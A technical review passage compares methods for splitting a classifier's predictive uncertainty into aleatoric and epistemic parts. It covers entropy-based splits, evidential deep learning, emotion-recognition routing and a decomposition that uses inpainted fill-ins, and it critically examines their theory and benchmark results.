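
In the entropy split, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates can't add up to more than a fixed maximum, however well the network is trained. With two classes the maximum is 0.693 nats, so if the aleatoric estimate reaches it, the epistemic estimate must be zero.

If a motorized tricycle is almost entirely hidden behind a van, both estimates should be high for a network that was not trained on any. But if the missing view raises the aleatoric estimate to 0.6, the epistemic estimate can be at most 0.093, and a warning set to go off at 0.1 will not go off however unfamiliar the vehicle is. De Jong and colleagues show the effect on artificial data in which two classes overlap more and more towards the right. With Monte Carlo dropout, the epistemic estimate rose beyond the left edge of the training data, as it should, but not beyond the right edge, where the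 aleatoric estimate was high.

More classes leave more room for mutual information. With ten classes the total can reach 2.303 nats, and an object that could equally well be either of two known classes uses only 0.693 of that. But as Aldomà and colleagues point out, mutual information also can't exceed $\ln M$ for $M$ networks, because learning which network is right only settles a choice among $M$ options. For the three ImageNet networks this limit is 1.10 nats, although the total for 1,000 classes can reach 6.91.

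Wimmer and colleagues have a deeper objection about a learner that knows nothing. Suppose every probability of "car" from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The entropy split gives 0.5 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.193 of epistemic uncertainty, although one would expect the epistemic estimate to be at its highest. That estimate is highest when half the networks are certain of "car" and the other half are certain of the opposite. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict better than it measures ignorance.

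They also prove that the problem isn't limited to this formula. If the total is the sum of the two estimates, and the total and the epistemic estimate start at the same maximum, the aleatoric estimate must start at zero, even for a truly ambiguous image. It therefore can't stay constant from the beginning, and can reach the right value only as data comes in.

The entropy split has a similar difficulty, although mutual information doesn't start at its maximum. The ignorant learner above starts with an aleatoric estimate of 0.5 for every image. If it then sees nine labels for one kind of image, all "car", exact Bayesian calculation lowers the estimate to 0.27, and after 99 such labels it is 0.05. If the labels are evenly divided, the estimate rises towards 0.693 instead. Even an ideal learner's aleatoric estimate would therefore change in the data experiment, unless the rises and falls happened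 to cancel out. Part of the failure on ImageNet may come from the formula, and better networks wouldn't fix that part.

### Other measures

Several groups have proposed replacements for mutual information. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and can use variance in place of entropy. If $p_m$ is the probability network $m$ gives to a class and $\bar p$ is the average over the $M$ networks, the split is

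$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(1-p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric estimate}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(p_m-\bar p)^2}_{\text{epistemic estimate}}$$

This removes one oddity of mutual information. Mutual information is 0.020 nats for two networks that output 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.075 nats for two that output 0.8 and 1, although the outputs differ by 0.2 in both pairs. The variance is 0.01 for both. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this split because it avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues listed.

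The aleatoric part still limits how much the networks can disagree. It is highest, at 0.25, when every network outputs 0.5, and the variance between networks is then zero. The same limitation applies to any measure of disagreement paired with an aleatoric estimate that peaks only at evenly spread probabilities, because all the networks make the same prediction at that peak.

Toure and Stephens point out that variance also has a weakness. It can't exceed $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, so if the average probability of "pedestrian" is 0.01, the variance is below 0.01 however much the networks disagree. They divide each class's variance by twice its average probability, which makes the sum over classes approximately equal to mutual information. For networks that give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0 and 0.02, the result is 0.005. For probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, the variance is the same, but the result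 is only 0.0001.

Toure and Stephens tested the measure on photographs of the retina, where a program had to choose which cases to refer to a doctor. The error was the share of patients with sight-threatening disease whom the program did not refer and classed as safe, summed over all possible numbers of referrals. It was 0.285 with the new measure, 0.436 with mutual information, 0.604 with total entropy and 0.650 with the variance of the dangerous classes. When the predictions came from Monte Carlo dropout, the advantage over mutual information almost disappeared (0.419 against 0.425). In the label-noise experiment, the new measure was usually slightly less entangled than mutual information in networks trained from scratch and slightly more entangled in pretrained ones. How the networks were trained affected entanglement far more than the choice between these two measures.

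*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) compares the networks with each other instead of with their average. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another, over all pairs of networks. For two networks that give "car" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.879 nats, compared with 0.368 for mutual information. The measure has no upper limit, and it is infinite if one network gives a class zero probability and another does not. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) criticizes this property and also shows that related measures can rise when the predictions are no more spread out than before.

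De Jong and colleagues also ran the pairwise measure and a variance-based split on ImageNet. The pairwise measure scored 0.419 and the variance split 0.407, compared with 0.248 for the entropy split. Almost all of the difference came from the noise experiment, where the epistemic estimate correlated with noise at 0.687 for the pairwise measure and 0.635 for variance. The aleatoric estimate's reaction to the amount of data was about 0.95 for all three, so neither alternative fixed this fault in the entropy split. These figures come from the same four noise levels, and a correlation doesn't measure the size of the leak.

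*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) places many of these measures in one family. An engineer chooses a loss, which sets the penalty for each wrong probability. The epistemic estimate is then the expected reduction in loss from learning which model is right. The usual logarithmic loss gives the entropy split, and squared error gives variance. The engineer can therefore fit the measure to the task, but the two parts still add up to the total. An overview in *probly* (2026) also lists measures for credal sets, which are sets of plausible probability distributions with no weights attached. Wimmer and colleagues had suggested moving beyond ordinary probability in this way, because a uniform distribution can represent either knowing nothing or knowing that all outcomes are equally likely.

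An estimate can also avoid the ceiling if it is calculated from something other than the networks' predictions. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) calculates both estimates from a detector's internal features and tests them on videos of moving people. The absolute correlation between the two was between 0.011 and 0.082 for every combination of dataset and detector, which the paper takes as confirmation that they are separate. As in the ImageNet benchmark, a low correlation alone proves little, but the aleatoric estimate also had a correlation of 0.48 with the size of the errors. Testing whether the aleatoric estimate follows noise and ignores missing data would require retraining the detector with fewer images and then with worse labels.

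## Evidential networks: learning ignorance from ordinary labels

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout are slow because they need several sets of predictions for every image. Evidential deep learning, named after a 2018 paper by Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, is meant to estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from a single run. The network outputs a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities rather than a single list, and engineers use the spread of that distribution as the epistemic estimate. The network has to learn this spread from ordinary training images with one label each.

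### Parameters that act like counts

For three classes, say car, cyclist and pedestrian, the network outputs three positive numbers, $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$. They define a Dirichlet distribution, whose density for the class probabilities $\theta_1,\theta_2,\theta_3$ is

$$p(\theta)\propto\theta_1^{\alpha_1-1}\,\theta_2^{\alpha_2-1}\,\theta_3^{\alpha_3-1}$$

Let the sum of the three parameters be $\alpha_0$. The probability of class $k$ has mean $m_k=\alpha_k/\alpha_0$ and variance $m_k(1-m_k)/(\alpha_0+1)$, so for a given mean, a larger sum gives a narrower spread. With parameters (1, 1, 1), every list of class probabilities is equally plausible. An ideal learner that starts with these parameters and sees labels for one kind of image adds 1 to the matching parameter for each label, so researchers call $\alpha_0$ the total evidence.

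Some use $\alpha_0$ itself as the epistemic measure, with low values meaning high uncertainty. Others apply the entropy split, which has an exact formula here. For whole-number parameters, the aleatoric estimate is

$$S(\alpha_0)-\sum_k\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\,S(\alpha_k),\qquad S(n)=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$$

and the epistemic estimate is the rest of the total. The table gives the results in nats for two outputs with the same average.

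| Parameters | Average probabilities | Standard deviation for "car" | Total | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| (20, 10, 10) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.08 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

The ideal learner reaches the first row after a single "car" label and the second after 37 labels, 19 of them "car". Both rows give the same prediction, but a few more labels could easily change it in the first row. A network that output the right parameters would therefore separate ignorance from ambiguity in one run. But a training set contains only labels, not how much evidence the network ought to have about each image.

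### Why one label per image is not enough

Suppose an engineer trains the network on its average prediction with the usual logarithmic loss. Both rows of the table give "car" a probability of 0.5, so both have a loss of 0.693 when the label is "car". They also tie for the other two labels, so the labels can't determine the total evidence with this loss.

Most evidential classifiers use a different loss, which averages over the distribution that the network outputs. Take two classes and squared error. Let $q$ be the probability of "car", with mean $m$ and variance $v$ in the network's output, and let $y$ be 1 if the label is "car" and 0 if not. Then

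$$\mathrm{E}\big[(q-y)^2\big]=(m-y)^2+v$$

The spread $v$ can only add to the loss. If seven of ten labels for one kind of image are "car", the best output is a mean of 0.7 with no spread, which means complete certainty about that probability after ten labels. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) makes this argument for a coin toss and proves it for every convex loss, including the squared and logarithmic ones.

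Practitioners counteract this with a penalty for confident outputs, which is $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the flat Dirichlet distribution. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what the network learns then. With the logarithmic loss, if $\eta_k$ is the share of labels that fall in class $k$ for a given kind of image, the best parameters are

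$$\alpha_k=1+\frac{\eta_k}{\lambda}$$

This formula depends on $\lambda$, which the engineer chooses, and not on the number of training images. For shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, a $\lambda$ of 0.025 gives (21, 11, 11) and an epistemic estimate of 0.023, while a $\lambda$ of 0.25 gives (3, 2, 2) and an estimate of 0.129. The first setting is right for a kind of image with exactly 40 labels. The aleatoric estimate also changes, from 1.025 to 0.950, although the labels are equally ambiguous in both cases.

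The problem is how often the loss applies the penalty. A Bayesian calculation uses one prior for the whole dataset, so the prior's influence fades as data arrives, but Bengs and colleagues point out that this loss applies a separate prior to every training image. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 divided by the number of labels would solve the problem for a coin, but not for photographs, because hardly any two are alike and nobody knows how many of the others count as evidence about a given one.

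The 2022 paper also has weaknesses. Shen and colleagues found that two of its three main proofs treat the entropy of a completely certain distribution as zero, when it is minus infinity. One of the two theorems fails as a result, while their own formula supports a stronger version of the other. The paper's simulation is also puzzling, because uncertainty did fall with more data. With a $\lambda$ of 10, the entropy of the output for a fair coin fell from 9.96 bits after 10 tosses, almost the maximum, to 4.87 after 100,000. The results depend almost entirely on $\lambda$ divided by the number of tosses. For example, the entropy is 6.53 bits both for a $\lambda$ of 0.1 with 100 tosses and for a $\lambda$ of 10 with 10,000. One would expect this if the simulation applied the penalty once for all the tosses together, in which case it didn't test the loss that evidential networks use.

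### Could a better loss fix it?

A loss is a strictly proper scoring rule if reporting the probability you actually believe, and no other, minimizes your expected loss. Logarithmic loss has this property, so someone who believes the probability of rain is 0.7 does best by reporting 0.7. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any loss has the same property when the report is a distribution over probabilities.

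Suppose Anna is certain that a coin is fair, while Ben is certain that it has either two heads or two tails and thinks both equally likely. Ben would learn which it is from one toss, whereas Anna has nothing left to learn about the coin. Both still give heads a probability of one half on the next toss. The loss compares a reported distribution with the result of that one toss, so any given report has the same expected loss for Anna as for Ben. If Anna does best by reporting her true belief, Ben also does best by reporting Anna's belief, so no loss of this kind can give both of them a reason to be truthful.

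Bengs and colleagues prove a related, more technical result for classification and regression losses that satisfy either of two sets of conditions, which they consider mild but not exhaustive. They conclude that learning epistemic uncertainty requires a prior, which then influences the uncertainty estimate.

Tossing the same coin twice would distinguish the two beliefs, because Ben expects the results to match every time and Anna expects them to match half the time. Several labels for the same image therefore contain information about spread that single labels lack.

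### A test against resampled training sets

These arguments concern the best possible solution, and real training may stop somewhere more useful. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, using an artificial problem with one input and two classes. They trained an ordinary network on each of 100 training sets drawn from the same source, and used the spread of the predictions as the reference for an evidential network of nearly the same design. The true probability of the positive class lay between 0.5 and 0.9. The training sets had 100, 500 or 1,000 points, all from the left half of the input range.

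Without a penalty, the evidential network's interval around its prediction nearly vanished at every sample size. A penalty with $\lambda = 0.01$ widened the interval, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially in the half without data. None of the six values of $\lambda$ tested between 0 and 0.5 brought the interval close to the reference. Jürgens and colleagues also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 points with the loss that uses only the average prediction. The parameters varied widely with the random starting weights, as expected if the labels leave the total evidence undetermined.

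The reference isn't the true epistemic uncertainty either, because the spread of the 100 predictions doesn't reflect any error they share. Jürgens and colleagues present it only as what one might expect a comparable evidential network to output. The evidential networks failed to match even this reference on a problem with a single input.

### More data, same estimate

Shen and colleagues tested this more directly on real images by training evidential networks on samples of different sizes. Test accuracy rose with the amount of data, but the average epistemic estimate stayed almost constant and never approached zero. In the ImageNet benchmark's similar test on CIFAR-10, by contrast, the deep ensemble's epistemic estimate fell sharply. An engineer therefore couldn't use the evidential estimate to decide when to stop collecting data.

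The same kinds of network can still detect unfamiliar images well. The table gives the AUROC of the epistemic estimate (mutual information) for networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers or heavily corrupted versions of the test images. The distilled ensemble in the last row is a single network trained to imitate 100 others.

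| Method | CIFAR-10: house numbers | CIFAR-10: corrupted | CIFAR-100: house numbers | CIFAR-100: corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, squared error | 0.962 | 0.987 | 0.687 | 0.505 |
| Evidential, logarithmic loss | 0.975 | 0.988 | 0.715 | 0.648 |
| Distilled ensemble | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.781 | 0.684 |

Detection requires only that unfamiliar images get less evidence than familiar ones. Shen and colleagues compare evidential networks to an existing type of detector, a network trained to give high total scores to familiar images and low ones to others. Their CIFAR-10 experiments fit this view. Smaller values of $\lambda$ always improved detection, so they used 0.0001 by default. By the formula above, that sets the total evidence for every familiar image at 10,010, as if the network had seen 10,000 labels for that kind of image.

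The success is also fragile. One method in the comparison had an AUROC of 0.178 on the house numbers when mutual information was the measure of epistemic uncertainty, so it usually gave them a lower estimate than familiar images. Its AUROC was 0.670 when the measure was the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution. Another method, also trained on examples of unfamiliar images, scored only 0.726. Its results improved when Shen and colleagues removed batch normalization, a common component that rescales a network's internal values during training.

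### Predicting the classifier's own errors

Mucsányi and colleagues found that the two evidential methods among the nineteen in the ImageNet benchmark were considerably better than the rest at predicting which of their own answers were wrong, even when the test included corrupted images. But both were also less accurate classifiers, and their advantage disappeared when they were compared under a requirement of similar accuracy.

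AUROC measures only how well uncertainty ranks a network's errors above its correct answers, so a less accurate network can score higher. Suppose a classifier makes ten errors, each with an 80% chance of ranking above a random correct answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.8. A second classifier makes those errors and ten more on the images where it is most uncertain. Its AUROC is the average of 0.8 and 1, or 0.9, although it is wrong twice as often. When the benchmark measured accuracy after discarding the most uncertain images, the evidential methods did worse than most. They may suit a system that can easily hand doubtful cases to a human, but they are less useful for a car that has to act on nearly every image.

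They didn't separate the two uncertainties either. Their two estimates were highly correlated, as with the other methods. The formula for the best parameters suggests that this could happen because both estimates depend only on the average probabilities if training gives every familiar image the same total evidence. With a $\lambda$ of 0.025 and three classes, an image whose label is always "car" gets an epistemic estimate of 0.020, and one whose labels are split 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 among the classes gets 0.023. The ambiguous image ranks higher on both estimates even if the network has seen equally many examples of each.

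### Distances instead of labels

Amini and colleagues extended the idea to regression in 2020, and others soon used a variant for lidar-based navigation. The network outputs a predicted value $\mu$ and three positive numbers, $\nu$, $a$ and $b$, with $a$ above 1. The aleatoric estimate is $b/(a-1)$. Dividing it by $\nu$, which serves as the measure of evidence, gives the epistemic estimate.

The main part of the loss compares the measured value with a bell-like curve whose width depends on $b$ and $\nu$ only through $b(1+1/\nu)$. When $a=3$, the outputs $b=2$, $\nu=1$ and $b=3.2$, $\nu=4$ both make this product 4, so they fit any set of measured distances equally well. Both give a total variance of 2, but the first splits it into 1 aleatoric and 1 epistemic, and the second into 1.6 and 0.4. The data therefore determine the total variance but not how it is split.

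A penalty term proportional to $|y-\mu|(2\nu+a)$ has to determine the split between aleatoric and epistemic variance. But it always pushes $\nu$ down, and as $\nu$ approaches zero, all the variance becomes epistemic. According to Shen and colleagues, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* shows that the optimum is degenerate in this way, which suggests that the method works in practice because training doesn't reach that optimum. Later versions changed the loss or the penalty, or combined several such distributions, but the split is still a design choice if the new penalty doesn't account for the amount of relevant data.

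### Repairs

To fix this, Shen and colleagues propose giving the network better targets. They trained 100 ordinary networks, each on a random 80% of the data, and then trained one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The coin argument no longer applies because the evidential network learned from 100 lists of probabilities per image instead of one label. About 20 of the 100 networks were trained without any given image, so the predictions for it don't agree merely because every network memorized its label.

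The epistemic estimate of this network did fall steadily as the training set grew. The network also detected unfamiliar images about as well as the best evidential methods on CIFAR-10 and clearly better on CIFAR-100. It runs only once per image, but it requires first training the 100 networks it imitates, and performance improved with the number of networks. It learned to imitate them only on training images, so on an unfamiliar street it must extrapolate how much they would disagree. Even a perfect imitation would repeat any error that all 100 networks share.

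Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, replaces the Dirichlet distribution with weights on sets of classes. A network might put 0.6 on "rain" and 0.4 on "rain or fog", which places the probability of rain between 0.6 and 1. The width of that range is the epistemic estimate. Manchingal reports that the method detects unfamiliar images better than traditional approaches do, and applies it to classifying the weather for autonomous racing cars. The coin argument applies to any output that the loss compares with one label at a time, including these weights. The width of the range may well be a useful warning sign, but the labels alone can't determine how wide it should be.

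## Ambiguous faces and covered images: two attempts of 2026 to tell causes apart

Most of the experiments so far score the aleatoric and epistemic estimates separately, but a machine has to act on both at once. Two studies from 2026 tie the estimates to actions. One sorts photographs of faces into those with ambiguous expressions and those too unfamiliar to judge. The other adds a third estimate, for information missing from a picture that a better view could supply.

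### Sorting faces

In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno argue that a program should report an ambiguous expression together with its ambiguity, but reject an image unlike its training data and pass it to a human. They trained five copies of DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, on the face photographs in FERPlus. Each photograph has ten votes on which of eight emotions the face shows. They used the entropy split to estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

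Under the routing rule, the program rejects an image if its epistemic estimate is above a threshold. Otherwise, if the aleatoric estimate is above a second threshold, the program "defers", which here means reporting the expression as ambiguous. It accepts all other images. Inoshita and Ueno chose to reject images when both estimates are high because they considered this safer. The program therefore correctly reports an ambiguous face as ambiguous only if its epistemic estimate is low.

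The rank correlation with annotator disagreement was 0.657 for the aleatoric estimate and 0.586 for the epistemic estimate. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but an epistemic estimate should hardly correlate with disagreement unless ambiguous faces are also rare. A single network trained on the annotators' vote shares instead of the majority label reached 0.671.

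To test for shift, Inoshita and Ueno corrupted the test images at five levels of severity. Over five main kinds of corruption, the mean AUROC for telling corrupted images from clean ones was 0.599 for the epistemic estimate and 0.587 for the aleatoric estimate. In 1,000 random pairs of a clean and a corrupted image, the epistemic estimate would rank about 12 more correctly. The abstract's higher figure for the epistemic estimate, 0.699, covers only the most severe corruption. At that severity, an ordinary network's confidence reached 0.663, but the epistemic estimate used five networks rather than one.

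The epistemic estimate's advantage over plain confidence also depended on the kind of corruption. At the highest severity it was 0.111 for pixelation and 0.077 for random noise, but close to zero for brightness. When a patch covered the centre of the face, the epistemic estimate did worse than confidence by 0.042. One possible reason is that all five networks respond to the missing mouth and nose with similarly uncertain answers, which lowers their confidence without making them disagree.

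### Whether the gaps support the routing

Each estimate was better than the other at its own task, and Inoshita and Ueno take this as enough for routing, though they acknowledge that both estimates rise under corruption. But the first step of the rule needs corrupted images to have higher epistemic estimates than clean, ambiguous faces. The epistemic estimate's slight advantage in detecting shift doesn't establish this, because the AUROC of 0.599 compares corrupted images with all clean faces, most of which are easy.

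Inoshita and Ueno make the right comparison in their routing test. They mixed clean and corrupted images in equal numbers and set the threshold so that the program rejected 70% of the corrupted ones. The last row of the table shows the result expected from rejecting images at random.

| Score used for rejection | Corrupted images rejected | Ambiguous clean faces rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic estimate | 70% | 82% |
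| One network's confidence | 70% | 90% |
| Random choice | 70% | 70% |

Rejecting images by the epistemic estimate kept 18.0% of the ambiguous faces, while rejecting them by confidence kept 9.8%. Inoshita and Ueno emphasize this 1.8-fold difference, but random rejection would have kept 30%. The epistemic rule was more likely to reject an ambiguous face than a corrupted image, which is the opposite of its purpose.

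The other routing results agree, and none reaches an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC for ranking corrupted images above ambiguous faces was 0.424 in this test and 0.492 in a larger comparison averaged over 30 random seeds. There, the ensemble's total entropy scored 0.453 and a single network's confidence 0.396, so more than half of the improvement over confidence came from using an ensemble, before splitting its entropy. A small classifier that combined seven uncertainty measures reached 0.476 on kinds of corruption it had not been trained on.

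If the mixture included mild corruptions, the test itself partly explains the weak result, since a slightly noisy face is hardly unfamiliar and may not need to be rejected. The epistemic estimate did better on 176 images that showed no face (AUROC 0.754). But it barely separated RAF-DB, another collection of faces, from FERPlus (AUROC 0.538). Inoshita and Ueno consider this desirable because, by a statistical measure, RAF-DB is less than half as far from FERPlus as heavy noise is. Yet accuracy fell from about 86% on FERPlus to 71% on RAF-DB, so the error rate roughly doubled without a useful warning.

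The gaps between the two estimates therefore don't support this routing rule. When the program only had to avoid errors by declining its least certain answers, one network's confidence did slightly better than the epistemic estimate, which required extra networks.

### A third term for missing information

The face study counts a covered face among the images to reject, although a human reviewer could not see the covered part either. Neither estimate is designed to measure how much another photograph would help.

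Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, add a term for this. They have in mind mainly language models, which can ask a user to clarify a vague question, but they also test the idea on pictures with a region masked out. Let $x$ be the masked picture and $z$ the complete one. Many complete pictures are compatible with $x$. Let $p_z$ be the true class probabilities for a complete picture, let $p$ be their average over all the pictures compatible with $x$, and let $q$ be the network's prediction. With the logarithmic loss, the expected loss of that prediction is

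$$-\sum_c p_c\ln q_c=H[p]+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The entropy $H[p]$ is the lowest expected loss anyone could achieve from the masked picture. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extra loss from predicting $q$ instead of $p$. Someone who could see the complete picture before answering would have an expected loss of only $\mathrm{E}_z\,H[p_z]$. Subtracting this from $H[p]$ and adding it back gives three terms:

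$$\underbrace{\mathrm{E}_z\,H[p_z]}_{\text{residual aleatoric}}+\underbrace{H[p]-\mathrm{E}_z\,H[p_z]}_{\text{specification}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The specification term is the expected benefit of uncovering the region. It equals the average divergence of $p_z$ from $p$, so it is never negative. Vashurin and colleagues suggest an action for each term. If the specification term is large, the machine should ask for the missing information, and if the epistemic term is large, engineers should improve the network. Neither step reduces the residual term, so the machine can avoid that part of the loss only by not answering.

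Suppose a van hides part of the road, and half of the possible complete pictures clearly show a pedestrian there while the other half show an empty road. The residual term is then 0 and the specification term is 0.693 nats. If a distant shape in plain view is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a signpost, the residual term is 0.693 nats and the specification term is 0. The labels would be evenly split in both cases, so, as Vashurin and colleagues point out, no number of pairs of masked pictures and labels can determine how to divide the uncertainty between the two terms. That also requires a model of what the mask may be hiding.

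### Filling in the picture

Vashurin and colleagues used generative models to fill in the masked part of a picture. GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model that accepts images, received the masked picture, listed up to five kinds of content that might be missing and gave each a probability. A program drew five times from this list, with repeats allowed. For each draw, the language model wrote a caption and an image generator painted the masked region to match, leaving the visible pixels unchanged. Neither model received the correct label or the hidden pixels.

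An ensemble of 20 networks then classified all five versions, which gave 100 lists of probabilities for each masked picture. Write $q_{k,m}$ for the output of network $m$ on version $k$, $\bar q_m$ for that network's average over the five versions, and $\bar q$ for the average of all 100 lists. The estimates are

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{100}\sum_{k,m}H[q_{k,m}]}_{\text{residual aleatoric}},\qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{20}\sum_m H[\bar q_m]-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{k,m}H[q_{k,m}]}_{\text{specification}},\qquad \underbrace{H[\bar q]-\frac{1}{20}\sum_m H[\bar q_m]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

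and they add up to $H[\bar q]$. The specification estimate uses the same arithmetic as mutual information, but it measures disagreement between versions of the picture instead of between networks. If every network gives "car" a probability of 0.9 for one version and 0.1 for another, the two versions produce a specification estimate of 0.368 nats, and the epistemic estimate is zero.

The epistemic estimate is still mutual information, but it is now computed from predictions averaged over the fill-ins. The method therefore splits the old aleatoric estimate into two parts, but does not prevent the networks from making the same mistakes.

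### Masks of 10%, 50% and 100%

For the main image test, Vashurin and colleagues trained the 20 networks from scratch, each on a different random resample of ImageNet. They covered 10%, 50% or 100% of the box around the object in 499 test photographs. They checked whether the specification estimate could be used to distinguish large masks from small ones, the residual estimate to detect wrong answers, and the epistemic estimate to detect 499 images from ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in forms such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures. The table gives the AUROC of every estimate on every test.

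| Test | Residual aleatoric | Specification | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% mask against 10% | 0.623 | 0.800 | 0.559 | 0.645 |
| 100% mask against 10% | 0.878 | 0.930 | 0.747 | 0.895 |
| Wrong answers, 10% mask | 0.863 | 0.760 | 0.846 | 0.864 |
| Wrong answers, 50% mask | 0.771 | 0.739 | 0.755 | 0.777 |
| Wrong answers, 100% mask | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0.742 | 0.850 |
| ImageNet-R, 10% mask | 0.861 | 0.747 | 0.856 | 0.862 |
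| ImageNet-R, 50% mask | 0.809 | 0.647 | 0.815 | 0.805 |
| ImageNet-R, 100% mask | 0.459 | 0.579 | 0.640 | 0.487 |

The new term was most distinct from the other estimates when the mask covered half the box. Its AUROC was 0.800, while that of the epistemic estimate was not far above chance. When the mask covered the whole box, all the estimates responded strongly, including the residual one, which is meant to describe the uncertainty that would remain without the mask.

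In principle, the average residual term shouldn't depend on the size of the mask, because averaging over the possible completions of each masked picture, and then over all masked pictures, gives the average over complete pictures. The AUROC could still rise above 0.5, because averaging over several fill-ins raises the residual term for pictures that were unusually clear. But a value as high as 0.878 suggests that the networks also find painted regions harder to classify than photographs. Vashurin and colleagues make the related point that masked images can themselves count as unfamiliar.

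The three estimates differed little on the other tests. The total was the best guide to wrong answers at every mask size, so splitting it doesn't help a machine that only needs to avoid errors. On ImageNet-R, the residual estimate was slightly ahead of the epistemic one with small masks and slightly behind with medium masks, but gaps of 0.005 mean little with about 500 images on each side. The specification estimate also reached 0.747 with small masks, so a machine that followed it would often request a better view of a painting when the style was the problem.

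The epistemic estimate clearly led only with the largest masks, where it scored 0.640. That comparison is flawed because the masks hid the whole object in the familiar photographs but may have left part of it visible in the unfamiliar images. ImageNet-R has no object boxes in this experiment, so Vashurin and colleagues covered random squares of the same average area in its images. This mismatch in masking would raise the residual estimate for the familiar photographs and could explain why the AUROC of that estimate fell below 0.5.

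Detecting paintings is also an indirect test of epistemic uncertainty when it is defined as extra loss. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best possible score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is an input's probability density among unfamiliar images divided by its density among familiar ones. This ratio doesn't depend on the loss, so even a perfect measure of extra loss could do poorly on the ImageNet-R test. On photographs with many human labels each, uncertainty methods ranked very differently at detecting unfamiliar inputs than at estimating extra loss.

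### Questions about pictures, and piano recordings

The separation was cleaner when Vashurin and colleagues used four models that answer questions about pictures in words. They covered a random square taking up 10% or 30% of each picture. The specification estimate identified the larger mask with an AUROC of 0.661, compared with 0.542 for the residual estimate and 0.507 for the epistemic one. Even a perfect estimate would score well below 1, because a random square may miss the part of the picture that matters for the question. When the question was only what the picture showed, and the masks covered part of the object's bounding box, the AUROCs were 0.690, 0.529 and 0.491, respectively.

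For comparison, they applied the ordinary entropy split to the masked pictures without filling anything in. As the mask on the object grew, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates both rose, and each kept roughly the same share of the total. From these estimates, an engineer could tell that the models were less certain but not that part of the picture was missing. With the fill-ins, only the specification share grew.

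The three terms separated best on sound. Twenty small networks had to name the composer of a piano recording with a silent gap, and another model filled the gap with plausible music. The specification estimate distinguished three-second gaps from one-second gaps with an AUROC of 0.970. The epistemic estimate was best at identifying recordings from another collection, at 0.715 to 0.804, while the residual estimate was at chance or below. The residual estimate was best at finding wrong answers. There were only 100 test excerpts, but each estimate scored highest on every test meant for it, which did not happen with the masked photographs.

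### Nearly uncorrelated estimates from features

*Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (November 2025) computes both estimates from a detector's internal features and reports that they are nearly uncorrelated. Its aleatoric estimate is the Mahalanobis distance of a detected region's features from the average features of a calibration set. Its epistemic estimate is a weighted sum of three scores, which measure how few similar examples lie nearby, how much the features of the nearest examples collapse into a few directions, and how much the features change between layers of the network.

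The correlation between the estimates is low partly because the method chooses the three weights to reduce it, as well as to better separate familiar from shifted samples. Optimizing the weights lowered the average absolute correlation from 0.23, with equal weights, to 0.047. Even 0.23 is far below the correlations in the ImageNet benchmark, so the features do provide two different estimates. But the stated range of 0.011 to 0.082 doesn't match the study's main results table, where half of the 16 combinations of dataset and detector fall outside it and the highest correlation is 0.197.

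Two estimates can differ without measuring aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Kumar et al. require an epistemic estimate to rise under dataset shift when the amount of noise is comparable, but they report no test on a known shift. They show that their estimate stays almost flat as detection quality changes and count this as evidence of separation, but a random number would also stay flat. The estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.24 between the smallest and largest of five related detectors, as one might expect if larger networks represent people better. However, the weights also changed from one detector to the next, so the fall doesn't come from the networks alone.

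The aleatoric estimate is doubtful for a different reason. According to the study, distance from the average features is sensitive to corrupted input but not to gaps in the training data. Yet the ImageNet benchmark used a closely related distance as an epistemic estimate. A motorized tricycle in perfect light could also be far from the average, and this method would then treat it as noise.

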